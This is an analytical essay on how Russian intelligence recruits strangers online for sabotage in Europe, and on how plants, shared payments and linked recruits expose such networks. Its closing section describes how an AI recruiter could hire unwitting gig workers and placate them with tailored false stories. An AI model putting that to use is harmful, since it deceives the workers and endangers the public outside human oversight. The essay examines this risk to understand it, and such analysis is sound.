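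A single request from a recruiter can reveal a larger plan. The recruiter who offered Vot Tak's reporter money to burn a NATO vehicle in Lithuania also offered to pay for information that would seem to confirm drone launches against Russia from Lithuanian territory. A few days later, The Insider reports, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was planning to launch drones from the Baltic states. The timing could be a coincidence, but it looks as if the recruiter revealed a propaganda claim in advance to a stranger who had done no work.

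Payments can connect people who have never met. RUSI describes a case attributed to the GRU in which three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from one broker's wallet. Analysts traced all three payments to the same source. If one of the three had been a plant, his payment could have helped police find the other two, even if he didn't know they existed.

Dividing a job between strangers doesn't fully protect it from a plant, because their tasks have to connect somewhere. UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region* describes two boys whom Russian handlers approached separately. The 17-year-old was to hide a package of screws and report its location, and the 16-year-old was to collect it and scatter the screws on a road. The SBU detained the older boy after he had set fire to several trucks, and uncovered the rest of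 the plan before anyone completed it. If either boy had been a plant, police waiting at the hiding place would have found the other boy, or at least the package.

A plant can also report a success that never happened, as Ukraine's military intelligence says it did by staging the death of Denis Kapustin. Even if the recruiter discovers the fraud, he can no longer carry out any plans that depended on that success.

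Several plants can pool what they know. If a recruiter gives 500 errands to 500 different people, each with a 2% chance of being a plant, there will be ten plants on average, and the chance of fewer than two is less than one in 2,000. Each plant sees only one errand, but the police can compare ten targets, conversations and payments for a shared account name, wallet or turn of phrase. This works only if the plants report to the same place or their employers cooperate. More than a quarter of the recruits in Schuurman's data operated in several countries, and plots that cross borders tie up investigators in each country, according to Daily Sabah. Still, investigators from nine countries, including the United States and Canada, have worked together on the parcel plot.

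### Recruits who know one another

Most recruits in Russia's campaign are not strangers to each other, although the argument for skipping screening assumes they are. About 90% of the people in ICCT's dataset acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups.

A network in Poland shows how this happens. *Puppets from the Telegram* (NGL.media, 2024) reports that the network planned to blow up a railway line that carried military equipment to Ukraine, and that its members put up hidden cameras and did smaller jobs such as graffiti. A man who called himself "Andrii" on Telegram assigned the tasks, paid for them, and introduced members to one another. Two of them, aged 22 and 19, became inseparable and recruited their friends. A teenager who earned $20 for each new contact brought in about fifty candidates. NGL.media estimates that the group completed at least 500 tasks.

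The Polish security service, the ABW, arrested 16 people one by one. In December 2023 a court in Lublin sentenced 14 of them, two of them to six years in prison. Andrii remained unidentified as of July 2024, and the Polish services thought more than ten other members might never have been identified. If they were right, about four in ten members escaped detection.

Such links change the calculation at the start of this section. Suppose that the recruiter loses the plant's own errand and every helper the plant leads the police to. With five helpers, the loss is equivalent to six recruits, just below the break-even point of 6.1, and with six helpers it is above that point. If a plant had exposed all 15 of the others arrested in Poland, the loss would have been equivalent to 16 recruits, and screening would have been clearly worthwhile.

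Rewarding recruits for bringing in friends solves a problem for a remote handler, who has little time and no local contacts, so the Polish case may not be just a matter of bad discipline. The instructions that Vot Tak's reporter received offered $100 for every newly recruited saboteur, according to OKO.press.

Genuine recruits can do the same damage as plants if the police catch them. In May 2022 a Latvian named Sergejs Hodonovičs dropped a handwritten note headed with the name of a military airfield. He had copied his instructions on to paper because Telegram was automatically deleting his messages. A landlady found the note, which mentioned a camera he had hired, and the rental shop had kept a copy of his identity document. According to NGL.media, investigators then traced his payments to Martins Griķis, a 20-year-old who found and paid people for a man called Alexander. Griķis cooperated,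 but he had never met Alexander, and nothing in the case file confirms who Alexander worked for.

Richard Moore, then head of Britain's MI6, said the criminals Russia hires "are not reliable, they are not particularly professional" and that his side could usually catch them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Eyes and Ears"—and Hands*. RUSI's workshop heard that recruiters often don't pay what they promise, which gives some recruits another reason to talk. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius expected €10,000 but got a used vehicle.

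When a recruiter uses such people, plants may be a small share of those who inform the police. Suppose police catch one in five of the 980 genuine recruits in the running example, and those people talk. The police would then have 196 sources in addition to the 20 plants. Screening would leave about 176 arrested recruits and 4 plants, so most of the sources would remain. But a plant can report before the fire, whereas an arrested recruit usually explains it afterwards.

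### Jobs that strangers can't do

Warning matters more when a job has many parts. Suppose a job needs several helpers, any plant among them ruins it, and each genuine helper does his part correctly 90% of the time. The 90% is invented, and it is high for people who answer such advertisements. The table compares a recruiter who takes everyone, 2% of whom are plants, with one who uses the imaginary screener, which lowers the share of plants to about 0.45%.

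| Helpers needed | Chance of no plant, everyone admitted | Chance of no plant, screened | Chance the job succeeds, everyone admitted | Chance the job succeeds, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% | 88% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 | 82% | 96% | 28% | 33% |
| 20 | 67% | 91% | 8% | 11% |

When helpers are unreliable, screening barely improves the chances of success for a job of any size, because ordinary mistakes ruin most attempts anyway. Weiss and Kopaleishvili describe such mistakes in the parcel plot, which had about a dozen helpers. One man couldn't find the flat where the parcels were waiting, so the handler had to start the sequence again. Another missed a pickup, apparently after a motorcycle accident. The consignment spent nearly a month circling the Baltic states, Poland and Moldova before anyone posted it.

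A recruiter can hire two people for every part. In the ten-part job, this raises the chance of getting all the parts done from 35% to 90% if there are no plants. But it also means hiring 20 helpers, with a 33% chance that at least one is a plant. The overall chance of success becomes 60% without screening and 83% with it. Good screening matters much more here because plants are now a bigger risk than carelessness.

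Some work can't go to strangers, because the worker needs skill or has to know what the work is for. ICCT classes 26 of its 172 people as believers, with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and all but one of them knew they were acting for Russian intelligence. They earned comparatively high sums, often several thousand euros, arguably because they would take on more sophisticated attacks. Saboteurs blew up part of a Polish railway line in November 2025, and officials blamed a man whom a Ukrainian court had already convicted in his absence. Ukraine's security service says he had previously worked for a named GRU officer, Daily Sabah reports.

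A mechanic in Kharkiv region seems to be a counterexample. Russian officers noticed his anti-Ukrainian comments on Telegram and gave him bombs to build for attacks on the railway, according to UNN's *Prepared sabotage on the railway near Kharkiv*. The SBU detained him in November 2025 before the attack, and he received a 15-year sentence. His handlers had chosen him for his views, and he could presumably have led the SBU to anything they sent him, so they probably lost more than they would have with a recruit who had only a can of paint.

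The ABW believes Russia is now moving from cheap one-time recruits to more professional operations that draw on organised crime, according to a report carried by Newswav. If so, Russia is giving up some of the protection that ignorant recruits provided so that it can attempt harder operations.

The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), an opinion article, disputes that Russia's recruits were ever disposable. It argues that Soviet services hoped every low-level agent would progress, and gave harder assignments to those who completed easy ones. On this view, letting agents get caught is a waste because it alerts the other side to the methods used. Schuurman's finding that more than a third of the recruits took part in several operations gives the argument some support, but a handler who is short of recruits would also reuse them, whether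 or not the service wanted to protect them.

Small jobs used as a trial period are a weak screen against plants. The same article describes two Japanese prisoners of war whom the Soviet Union recruited and sent home after the Second World War. Both at first reported by radio. Masaji Shii found work as a linguist with US Army counterintelligence and did real damage, while Mitsuhashi Masao became a double agent for the Americans. The Soviet service believed both were productive agents and assigned the same officer to handle them in person. Mitsuhashi had passed his trial period as easily as Shii, and he could now recognize a KGB officer by sight.

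A trial period is better at weeding out fabricators and people who lose their nerve than at catching plants. An undercover officer could spray some graffiti with his superiors' permission, and if the recruiter then felt safe enough to trust him with something larger, the officer could do more damage.

### What an AI recruiter would change

Russian handlers already recruit this way without an AI and with hardly any screening. The Insider reports that Vot Tak has counted more than 20 million advertisements with concealed offers of sabotage in Telegram job chats since the start of 2026, so a lack of advertising isn't limiting them. Any difference an AI made would mostly be in the organisation above the recruits.

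Human handlers delegate because they run out of time. Andrii left much of the recruiting to his recruits, and Griķis took a commission for finding people and checking that they were reliable. Middlemen also steal, as in the plot Ukrinform describes, where the two men in charge promised the recruit only 40% of the money and planned to split the rest without telling their GRU superiors. An AI could deal with every helper itself, so it wouldn't need to introduce recruits to each other or pay them to bring friends. That would remove the weakness through which the Polish network lost most of its members.

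But the middlemen also protected the people behind them. The head of Latvia's State Security Service regards chains of intermediaries as a deliberate way to hide the real customer, according to NGL.media, and investigators there got no further than Alexander. If every helper deals directly with the AI, even a plant given the smallest errand is one step away from it. The GRU officers and their handlers were also protected by a border, whether they were in Crimea, Azerbaijan or Russia itself. An AI runs on somebody's computers and pays from somebody's accounts, and a company or a court might be able to close these unless a state protects the AI. So even a plant who has carried only one parcel could cause a large loss.

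An AI's aims would matter too. Russia benefits somewhat even when a fire goes out or a saboteur is put on trial, because its campaign is partly meant to frighten people. An AI that needed a particular machine built or a package delivered to a particular laboratory would get nothing from a failed attempt, and it would have to worry about the ten-part job in the table.

An AI recruiter may do better with unwitting helpers than with disposable ones. Workers on RentAHuman already apply for small, odd errands without knowing who the employer is. Kovacs became suspicious because the arrangements made no sense for massage pillows. A worker who thinks a clumsy program designed the errand might not expect it to make sense, and an AI could answer his questions with a plausible story tailored to him. Nobody has tested this. But the AI would then have many helpers with no crime of their own to hide.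 One who later saw his parcel on the news would still have the messages on his phone and no reason to keep quiet about who sent them.
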